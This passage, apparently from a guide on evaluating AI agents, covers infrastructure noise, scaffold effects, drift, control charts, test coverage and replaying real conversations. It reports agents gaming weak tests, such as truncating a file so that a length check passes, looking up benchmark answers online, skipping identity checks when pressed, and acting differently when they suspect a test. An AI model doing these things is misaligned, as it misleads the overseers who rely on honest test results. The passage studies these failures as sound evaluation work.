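A digest also doesn't cover anything the agent downloads during a trial. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed images, but its tasks had internet access, and in nine of them something outside the image later changed. This is one reason for the network field. The other is that an agent with web access may look up the answer, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on SWE-Bench Pro. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

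### The same test on larger machines

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, shows how much a machine's limits can affect a score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a cluster in Google's cloud and got scores that didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the test environment, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

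The difference came from how the servers enforced limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit, and the system kills any container that exceeds its hard limit. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark specified for each task, so a brief memory spike could end a trial. The leaderboard's servers allowed such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specified amounts to no limit at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. These are the results at three of the settings:

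| Limit | Trials that crashed | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Specified amount | 5.8% | – |
| 3 times the specified amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within the noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources up to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed were not on track to solve the task anyway.

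Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, so at least 2 points of the gain must have come from trials that would not have crashed at the lower setting. With more memory, agents could install large packages or run heavy test programs, so some approaches that had been impossible began to work. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory, so the memory limit affects which model looks better.

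Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount of resources and the hard limit separately. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the specified amount met both conditions. Version 4.0 of the benchmark uses Anthropic's method to set its resources.

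Excluding the crashed trials as infrastructure errors would have made the agent look better than it was, because most of those trials would have failed anyway. Some crashes are also partly the agent's fault, because it chose the approach that used up the memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each with different amounts of memory, and the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory.

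Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the set-ups are documented and match, because moderate differences in resources moved scores by almost 2 points and ordinary sampling error adds another 1 or 2. That threshold is too low for many published results. With a pass rate near 50%, an error bar of 2 points each way takes about 2,400 trials, whereas a single run of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks has an error bar of about 10 points each way, even on identical machines.

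When a test has a time limit, the machine's speed also matters. In *WingBench*, checking one wing can take up to 6.5 hours, so a proposed design may miss the time limit on a slower or busier computer. The provider's speed matters for the same reason. Because Terminal-Bench limits time, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that it ran no more than four agents at once on each server and paid for the provider's "fast" service. It didn't measure how much the faster service helped.

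### Was it the model or the scaffold?

Changing the scaffold can change a score more than changing the model. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Leaderboards still tend to list the whole score as the model's.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that such scores can't support comparisons between models on long tasks unless people know what surrounded each model. By "harness" they mean roughly the scaffold, plus execution limits, such as the maximum number of steps, that an evaluation harness often sets. They propose a disclosure card with seven headings. The right-hand column describes the most elaborate scaffold they tested:

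| Heading | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, limits | Docker containers; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Tool list, descriptions, error messages | Relevant tools only, with short descriptions |
| Context | What the model sees at each step | At most 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps |
| Scheduling | Retries, stopping, returning to earlier states | Three attempts; can go back up to three saved states |
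| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs; ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on the model's output | Self-checks; detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | List of permitted tools |

The card describes a scaffold in more detail than the shop's record does. But it has no field for memory or processors, so it wouldn't have shown the differences in Anthropic's experiment.

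Two cards can show that set-ups differ, but not how much each difference contributed to the scores. For that, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with everything else the same. Suppose B has both a new model and a new scaffold, and the shop also tests the two missing combinations (invented numbers):

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
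| Old model | 80 (version A) | 85 |
| New model | 78 | 84 (version B) |

The new scaffold adds 5 points with the old model and 6 with the new one. The new model scores 2 points lower than the old one in the old scaffold and 1 point lower in the new scaffold. B's four-point lead would then come entirely from the scaffold, and the shop could do better by using the new scaffold with the old model, which may also be cheaper.

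The same grid splits the variation in scores into three parts:

total variance = variance between models + variance between scaffolds + interaction

The first part is the variance of the models' average scores, and the second is the variance of the scaffolds' average scores. The rest is the interaction, which arises when a scaffold helps one model more than another. In the shop's grid, the scaffold accounts for 92% of the total, the model for 7% and the interaction for 1%. With only one run of each combination, these figures also include chance differences, so each combination needs several runs.

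Zhang and colleagues ran a larger grid of three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one does, and it also shortens the history that the model sees. The full one adds checks on the agent's work and can return to an earlier state. Each pass rate is an average of two runs:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
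|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by only 2.5 to 5. The paper's headline result is that scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as models, but both sides of that ratio include the interaction between scaffold and model. When the interaction is counted separately, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variance, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

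The best model was different in each scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, the models' order reversed in six of nine cases. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one trial in 200.

The choice of models and scaffolds strongly affects such a split. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were almost level on a coding leaderboard, and deliberately made one scaffold bare. Testing a weak model and a strong one in three good scaffolds could easily give the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks and closely matched models, and do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal. They also concede that scaffolds affect the leaderboards they would use to decide which models are closely matched.

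The two runs of each combination also differed surprisingly little, never by more than one point. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to more than 3 points on 100 tasks. Other teams should therefore repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

The general point that a scaffold's effect depends on the model has better support. Zhou and colleagues tested three scaffolds on five sets of questions. Compared with the model answering alone, all three lowered a Qwen model's scores on every set, while one of them raised a Gemma model's scores on every set. Using one scaffold for all models makes a comparison cleaner, but the result may still favour the models that suit that scaffold.

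### What a complete record can't do

A complete record makes it easier for someone else to find a fault and work out which results it affected, but it doesn't make a result valid. An agent that does nothing would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks even if the harness recorded every setting perfectly.

Published materials may not be enough to repeat a run. The agents' prompts and tools in *WingBench* are available, but the program that managed the original sessions is not, and the old records don't establish that every run used identical hardware. Providers can also withdraw hosted models. *DMAIC-Bench* keeps its outputs and settings partly so that people can still examine the evidence when they can no longer run the models.

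The shop can save B's scaffold, environment image and transcripts, but not the model. If the provider withdraws the model, the team can still regrade B's 500 trials with a better grader, but it can't test B on a new task.

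## Has the result changed because the system did, or because something else did?

Suppose the shop's team runs version B on the same 100 tasks every week, changes nothing itself, and sees the score fall. This is drift, an unintended change in repeated results over time. The cause may be an unannounced change to the hosted model, or a change to a software library that the scaffold uses, the judge, or a website that a task depends on. A score can also rise without real improvement if test answers have leaked into a model's training data. The team has to find the cause before reacting, because a stricter judge lowers the score without making the service worse for customers.

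### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In mid-2023, many users thought that GPT-4 had become worse since its release, and a study seemed to confirm it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4:

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed without any editing | 52% | 10% |
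| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia lookups | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The prime-number row comes from a revised version of the study. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers in the original were prime. A script that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The default guess had changed, which looked like a collapse in ability because the right answer on the original test was always "prime".

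Chen and colleagues' revision added 500 composites. The June version called nearly every number composite, so its 51.1% is about what it would get by always giving the same answer. The March version scored 84%, which is better than the reply suggests, because even if it got every prime right, it must also have got at least 340 of the 500 composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, but about 82% of the composites in the study's range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could probably spot composites with small factors and guessed "prime" for the rest.

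The code result had a different problem. The June version put marks around its code to format it for a chat window, and the grader rejected them. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, though with only 50 problems the improvement could be luck. The June version's original 10% pass rate was still a real failure for anyone whose software ran the output directly.

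The original report would have revealed all this if it had stated how often each version answered "prime" and had scored each assertion separately, with one result for "the output contains only code" and another for "the code passes its tests".

These objections don't explain all of the decline. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to count "happy numbers", integers defined by a calculation on their digits, and accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The June version had stopped working through the steps, although the prompt asked it to. Without that request, the March version scored only 27.0%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability, which seems right. They also warn that such a change can break a product just as badly.

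### Faults that the evaluations missed

OpenAI sold the March and June versions of GPT-4 as separate snapshots, so users knew the model had changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in August and September 2025 that Claude users had no such warning about.

Starting on 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers, and their later messages were likely to go there too. A wrong setting on other servers made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A code change at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most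 probable token from the model's choices. Anthropic began releasing fixes on 2 September.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. The scores were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged response didn't always lead to a failed task. Symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, which matters because a test on separate, healthy servers can't detect a routing error.

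In spring 2026 the trouble was in the scaffold. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its products, none of which affected the model's own interface:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium to shorten waits. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it on every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had done things.
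- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions.

The reasoning bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and a harness that runs each task without a break would never trigger it. The prompt change was easier to isolate. Engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They removed the new line on 20 April.

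A thorough search doesn't always find a single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, by testing hardware, program versions and prompts separately. Some older hardware did slightly worse, repeated summaries of long conversations hurt performance, and a bug in under 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-answer. Two months of prompt changes had no measurable effect. Users were also connecting more tools to Codex over time, so the work they gave it had changed too.

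### Is it drift or noise?

Before looking for a cause, a team has to decide whether the score has really moved. It can use a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. The team collects results from a period in which nothing changed, uses their mean and standard deviation to set limits, then plots each new result and investigates any that fall outside those limits.

Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the median in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. If the scores follow a bell curve, a stable system falls more than 2 standard deviations below its mean in 2.3% of weeks, and more than 3 below in 0.135%. Multiplying by 52 gives the false alarms per year. The last three rows show how many weeks, on average, the team would wait for an alarm after a real fall:

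| | Alarm 2 deviations below the mean (3 points) | Alarm 3 deviations below the mean (4.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | about 1.2 | about 0.07 |
| Wait after a fall of 1.5 points | 6 weeks | 44 weeks |
| Wait after a fall of 3 points | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Wait after a fall of 6 points | 1 week | 1 week |

The stricter limit, 3 standard deviations, gives about one false alarm every 14 years, but the team may not notice a small decline for most of a year. Running the suite four times a week and plotting the average halves the standard deviation. With the same limit, the team then detects a fall of 1.5 points in about 6 weeks instead of 44, but needs four times as many runs.

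Even a very good chart of pass rates would have been little help in detecting the first Claude fault in its early weeks. If 0.8% of trials had gone to the wrong servers and every one had failed, the score would have dropped by at most 0.8 points, and the 3-deviation alarm would have taken almost three years on average to go off. Checks for specific symptoms do better. A model that is working properly almost never puts Thai characters into an English answer, so a few cases are enough to justify an investigation, and Anthropic has added a test for them.

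False alarms become more common when a harness checks more often or tracks more measures. With the 3-deviation limit on 20 separate measures, the team can expect about 1.4 false alarms a year, instead of 0.07 with one measure. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the common practice of repeating a significance test at the 5% level every time a new result arrives. The repeated tests raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

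A chart should have an upper limit too, because an unexplained rise may mean that the judge has become lenient or that answers have leaked.

### A control for each source

When an alarm persists in a second run, the team can hold one part of the evaluation fixed at a time:

| Possible source | Control | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | An open model that the team runs itself from saved weights, on the same tasks | The agent's score moves and the open model's doesn't |
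| Scaffold or its libraries | The old scaffold with its exact library versions, run in the same week | The old scaffold still gets the old score |
| Judge | Old transcripts, regraded by today's judge | The old transcripts get different grades |
| Websites or data | Recorded routes, replayed without a model | The routes no longer reach the right page |
| Leaked answers | New tasks that nobody has published | The score rises only on the published tasks |

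The frozen open model needs a middling score on the tasks, because one that fails nearly everything has no room to fall.

Hosted models sometimes change without notice. While building HAL, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights but keep the same endpoint, the address programs send requests to. They also found that services such as OpenRouter, which forward requests to many hosts, could by default serve versions of a model with different numerical precision under the same name. Lower precision saves memory but can change the output.

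A team can also monitor the endpoint directly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its possible first tokens and looked for lasting shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned these probabilities. For endpoints that don't, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compare samples of ordinary output from a fixed set of prompts. Either method can show that something has changed but not whether the agent has become worse, so the team still has to run its tasks.

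An unchanged scaffold can break too. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI broke several agent scaffolds by removing an option from the interface for two of its models. If the old scaffold fails as well, the team should check the error messages for such a change before attributing the failure to the model.

A newer version of a judge model isn't reliably stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. With Mistral, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, but an average score would have shown only a modest shift. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on known examples before switching to it.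 If all the scores have moved together, the team can adjust for the difference. If the order has changed, the team has to rescore the old items. If the new judge no longer separates good work from bad, the team shouldn't use it.

Li uses a similar idea for continuous monitoring, with a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Changes to the product can't affect those examples, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed. The method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. As *PromptOps* (2026) points out, though, an unchanged judge can agree less with people when it starts to see new kinds of cases, and a fixed set contains none of those. The team therefore also needs some fresh human labels.

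Regrading is harder to interpret when the judge consults live websites. *EverydayBench* (2026) regraded the same stored runs against the current web. Their average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30, because pages that had supported the agents' answers had changed. Grading against the current web is deliberate, since an outdated answer is less useful, but anyone comparing the scores needs to know the date of grading. Saved copies of the pages would make it possible to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the web.

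Reference answers go out of date too. *WebFovea* (2026) found that the stored answers for 13 of 100 web tasks no longer matched the live site or used a different definition, and it recommends keeping a dated screenshot with each answer. *PersonaTrail* (2026) keeps a task if at least three replays of recorded routes still reach the right page, a check that requires no model calls. If fewer do, a capable model receives the answer and looks for a new route, because a redesigned page may still contain the information.

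Repairs to a benchmark can also cause drift. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one group dropped 55 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another group changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe into a search for one with at least 4.5 stars. To compare models fairly on live sites, *RMSWeb* (2026) runs them all on the same tasks in the same period.

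Closing the network stops an agent from looking up a solution but not from reproducing one from its training data, so leaked answers need a different control. For their coding test, Chen and colleagues chose the 50 newest easy problems on a practice site. Public solutions to the earliest of these dated from December 2022. New tasks may be harder than old ones, so a team that compares scores on published tasks and new private ones should run an older model on both sets. If the older model scores the same on both, while a new model gains 10 points on the published tasks and 3 on the private ones, leaked answers may explain the 7-point difference.

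### One bad week at the shop

In the invented example, the shop has been running version B every week. B's scores average 83% with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the alarm, set three standard deviations below the average, is at about 75%. One Monday B scores 73%, and a second run gives 74%.

The team regrades its stored transcripts, and they still average 83%, so the grader hasn't changed. The scaffold and the environment image are also unchanged. Then the team runs its frozen open model, which passes 53% of the tasks instead of its usual 62%. A change in B's hosted model couldn't have caused that drop.

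Both agents talk to the same simulated customer, which is also a hosted model. In the new transcripts, the customer often gives the order number only after the agent has asked twice, and more conversations reach the message limit. The team switches the simulated customer to an open model with saved weights. Because this changes the test, the team starts a new chart and reruns A and B before comparing them.

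## What did the tests not cover?

The shop's weekly chart follows the same 100 tasks, so it can't reveal a fault that none of them triggers. Four kinds of gap can hide such a fault, and each needs its own line in the report. These are the lines for version B, with invented figures:

| Gap | Line in the report |
|---|---|
| The team planned a task but didn't finish running it | First run: 100 tasks planned, 100 started, 98 completed |
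| A task ran, but no assertion checked a requirement | Check for an earlier refund: ran in 0 of the 350 trials that needed it |
| No task covers a behaviour under some condition | 7 of 18 possible combinations have any trials |
| Customers do things unlike any task | 10% of sampled real conversations fit no tested condition |

### Tasks that never ran

In the case that Epoch AI described, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, so its scores on the full benchmark are uncertain. Suppose a model passes 330 of the 477, or 69.2%. Its score on all 500 could be from 66.0%, if it failed the other 23, to 70.6%, if it passed them all. That 4.6-point range is wide for this benchmark, where the top five agents on the leaderboard were within 2.4 points of one another at the end of 2025, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

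The missing tasks may also differ from the rest. When Wang and colleagues collected failed runs to study, they dropped seven transcripts longer than 200,000 characters because nobody could read them in one pass. Six came from the same small collection, and the runs they kept from it were mostly short. A harness that loses its longest or most complicated tasks is also left with an unrepresentative sample, and its score will probably be too high.

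A report should therefore give both numbers, 477 and 500, and list the missing tasks. Readers can then recalculate another model's score on the same 477 tasks and compare the models fairly.

### Requirements that no assertion checked

A task can run to the end without anyone checking everything that matters. Wang and colleagues propose a ratio for this:

check coverage = required checks that ran in time / checks that applied

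A check applies when something in the trial makes it necessary. For example, each refund requires a check of whether the shop has already refunded that order. This check has to run before the payment if it is a live safeguard, or before the verdict if it is an assertion in a harness.

Wang and colleagues recommend a separate ratio for each type of requirement, because many easy checks can hide a missing one. Suppose the agent sends ten messages and makes one payment. The harness checks the tone of every message but doesn't check for an earlier refund. Overall coverage is 10 of 11, or 91%, but coverage of the requirement that protects the shop's money is zero.

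The ratio counts every check that ran, even weak ones. For example, an assertion that checks only whether a refund exists will run every time, and it will pass an agent that refunds $600 for a $60 headset. Someone has to examine the passing results to find weak assertions.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what the tests in five coding benchmarks missed. An AI agent broke each task's instructions into separate requirements and noted which ones the existing tests covered. It then read the code from a passing trial, looked for requirements the code might violate, and wrote a new test for each suspected violation. A new test counted only if the code failed it and the benchmark's reference solution passed it. A second AI agent discarded tests that demanded something the instructions hadn't asked for.

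In one task, a compressed file had to be smaller than another. The agent's code cut off the end of the file, with the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The result was no longer a valid compressed file, but the official test compared only the files' lengths.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Passing trials | Rejected by new tests | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
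| DeepSWE | 113 | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 13 | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 2 | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All | 1,359 | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

Overall, about one pass in three was false, but most of the rejected trials came from DeepSWE. Without that benchmark, the share falls to 18.6%. SWE-Marathon had the highest rate, but that rate is based on only two tasks because the audit left out those that needed a graphics processor or took extremely long. Still, DeepSWE's developers had written its tests by hand specifically to avoid weak ones, so careful test-writing doesn't eliminate false passes.

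The share of false passes also depends on how strictly one reads the instructions. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also tried auditing only a few trials per task and reusing the new tests on all the others. This method rejected 1,863 trials, but the full audit had rejected only 49% of those. They attributed most of the disagreement to ambiguous instructions. A test that the reference solution passes can evidently still enforce a requirement that a reasonable programmer wouldn't have inferred.

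The audit examined only passes, so it could only lower the scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro also found tests that rejected working solutions, so 36.4% isn't a fully corrected pass rate for that benchmark.

Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified by having a language model write plausible but wrong solutions, then adding tests to catch them. In one task, a program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 solutions that skipped the conversion had passed. Overall, the new tests rejected 19.8% of the 11,041 solutions from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

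That is well above the 7.6% that Yao and colleagues found on the same benchmark, but the two figures don't contradict each other because the agents and tests were different. New tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected theirs by hand, found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference solution, and corrected them. A person should check new tests before a harness relies on them.

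### Behaviours and conditions with no task

Better assertions can't help with a situation that no task creates. A grid of behaviours against conditions makes these situations visible. The following one covers B's five runs of the shop's original 100 tasks. Each task counts in the row for the behaviour it mainly tests. The entries are numbers of trials, with the number of tasks in parentheses, and a dash marks a combination that shouldn't arise:

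| Behaviour | Plain request | Customer corrects a detail | Customer pushes back | Payment tool times out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies identity before paying | 150 (30) | 25 (5) | **0** | **0** |
| Refunds the right amount | 125 (25) | 50 (10) | **0** | **0** |
| Declines refunds after thirty days | 75 (15) | **0** | 25 (5) | – |
| Refuses to pay twice | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Hands unclear cases to a person | 50 (10) | **0** | **0** | – |

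Eleven cells are empty. The most worrying is in the first row, where a customer presses the agent to skip the identity check, because a thief would do this. Most of the agents that Devanathan and colleagues tested made an exception when simply asked for one, so the shop has no reason to assume that B would refuse. The last column is also empty, so double payments after a timeout are untested.

Each added variable multiplies the number of cells in the grid. If the shop served customers in three languages, the grid would have 60 cells instead of 20, and if it also had two kinds of account, the grid would have 120. No team will fill them all, so it makes sense to start with the cells where a failure would do the most harm and publish the others as empty.

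Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced grids like this to language-model testing with a method called CheckList. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- simple cases with a known answer
- changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another
- changes that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding an insult to a complaint.

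They tested the method on 18 people with experience in language processing, who had two hours to find faults in a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. A third of them worked unaided, a third received a list of abilities to test, and a third received the list and a tool that generated examples from templates. These are the averages per person:

| | Unaided | List | List and templates |
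|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The second row is expected, since people who had a list would test more of the abilities on it. The extra bugs they found are better evidence that the list helped. Most of the gain came from the list alone, which takes almost no effort to provide. The groups were small and participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a new person who rated the bugs again got nearly the same totals.

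A filled cell can still mislead. Two of the models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, both now very old, were over 91% accurate on ordinary film-review sentences with a negation. A grid built from those sentences would have shown negation as covered. But the models failed 74% and 30% of the time on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". So the number of trials in a cell doesn't show how varied they were, which is one reason to report the number of tasks as well.

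### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose an agent completes 100 independent trials without breaking a particular rule. If it breaks the rule with probability p in each trial, the chance of no violations is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At p = 3%, that chance is still about 5%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month would break the rule about 300 times a month.

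In general, n clean trials rule out only rates above roughly 3/n. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, the shop would need about 3,000 trials without a violation. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers, warns that "zero events detected" doesn't mean a treatment is harmless and tells them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. With a judge that catches 80% of violations, 100 trials without a flag rule out only rates above 3.7%.

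Repeated trials of the same task may not be independent. The grid has 50 trials of unclear cases, from ten tasks. Suppose B made no wrongful payment in any of them. If the repeats were independent, the shop could rule out rates above 5.8%. If B always does the same thing on a given task, the shop has only ten results and could only rule out rates above 26%. The true limit is between the two.

No practical number of trials is enough to detect very rare behaviours. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method extrapolates from existing trials,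 so it can't forecast behaviour under conditions that were never tested.

### Real uses unlike any task

A team that chooses its own rows and columns can only list situations it has thought of. To find the others, it has to compare its tasks with real use.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared coding-agent benchmarks with real use by applying the same labels to 718 real requests from developers and 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and added little or nothing else. Only 7% of the benchmark problems gave so little detail. Most of the real requests were also casual in tone, while nearly all the benchmark problems were formal.

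They then rewrote 381 benchmark problems to resemble the real requests. The pass rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Changing the tone or removing the steps to reproduce a bug made little difference. For bug fixes, describing the desired behaviour mattered most and made a difference of about 8 points. A grid for coding agents therefore needs a column for missing information more than one for casual language.

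Some of the drop may be unfair to the models, because a shorter request can leave out details that the original tests still require. Real developers can also answer the agent's questions or correct it, but this test didn't allow a second message. The difference between 88% and 7% doesn't depend on either of these limitations.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It finds that agent development centres on programming, while most employment and economic value are in other kinds of work.

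The shop can make the same comparison by labelling a random sample of real conversations with the conditions from its grid (invented figures again):

| Condition | Share of tasks | Share of real conversations | B's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 80% | 50% | 88% |
| Customer corrects a detail | 15% | 25% | 68% |
| Customer pushes back | 5% | 15% | 48% |
| Payment tool times out | 0% | 2% | unknown |
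| None of these | 0% | 8% | unknown |

B's average of 83% applies to the mix of tasks in the first column of figures. With the real mix, the three tested conditions contribute 68 percentage points and the untested 10% of conversations could add between 0 and 10, so B's pass rate with real customers would be between 68% and 78%. That range is too narrow because the 48% comes from only five tasks.

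### Replaying real conversations

A company that already has a model in use can also test a new version on messages its customers wrote. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. They cut past conversations off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies. After the release, they compared these forecast rates with the real ones. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations.

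For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, and one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as forecast. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and the real system, such as tools that behaved differently. To avoid such differences, the shop would have to restore its order database to the state it was in when each customer wrote.

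The replays by Williams and colleagues left out business customers, OpenAI's coding product and any conversation with an attached file. A replay also contains only what people asked the old version to do, and they may ask for other things once a new version can do more.

No list of conditions is complete. Ribeiro and colleagues describe theirs as a starting point. When they gave it to a Microsoft team that sold a service for detecting positive and negative opinions, the team soon added more conditions, including complaints that depend on an unstated expectation, such as a hotel guest writing that there was no air conditioning. Every report should therefore keep the shop's row for "none of these", and someone should read the conversations in it to decide which new tasks to write.

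A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, even if the task is closely matched, because it may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. In the study by Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and far more often in traditional evaluations. B may also suspect a test because the shop's test database holds only a few dozen orders and the payment tool moves no money. The team can search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. If B is more careful when it suspects a test, its rate of rule-breaking with real customers could exceed any limit calculated from its test trials.

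## How should the report be laid out, and what do published evaluations actually disclose?

The shop's team now knows far more about version B than the person approving the release has time to read. A report with three layers can serve both. The top layer is a one-screen summary of the figures that could change the decision. The middle layer is a table with a row for each task, which helps engineers find what to fix. The bottom layer holds the transcripts and settings, so others can check the results.

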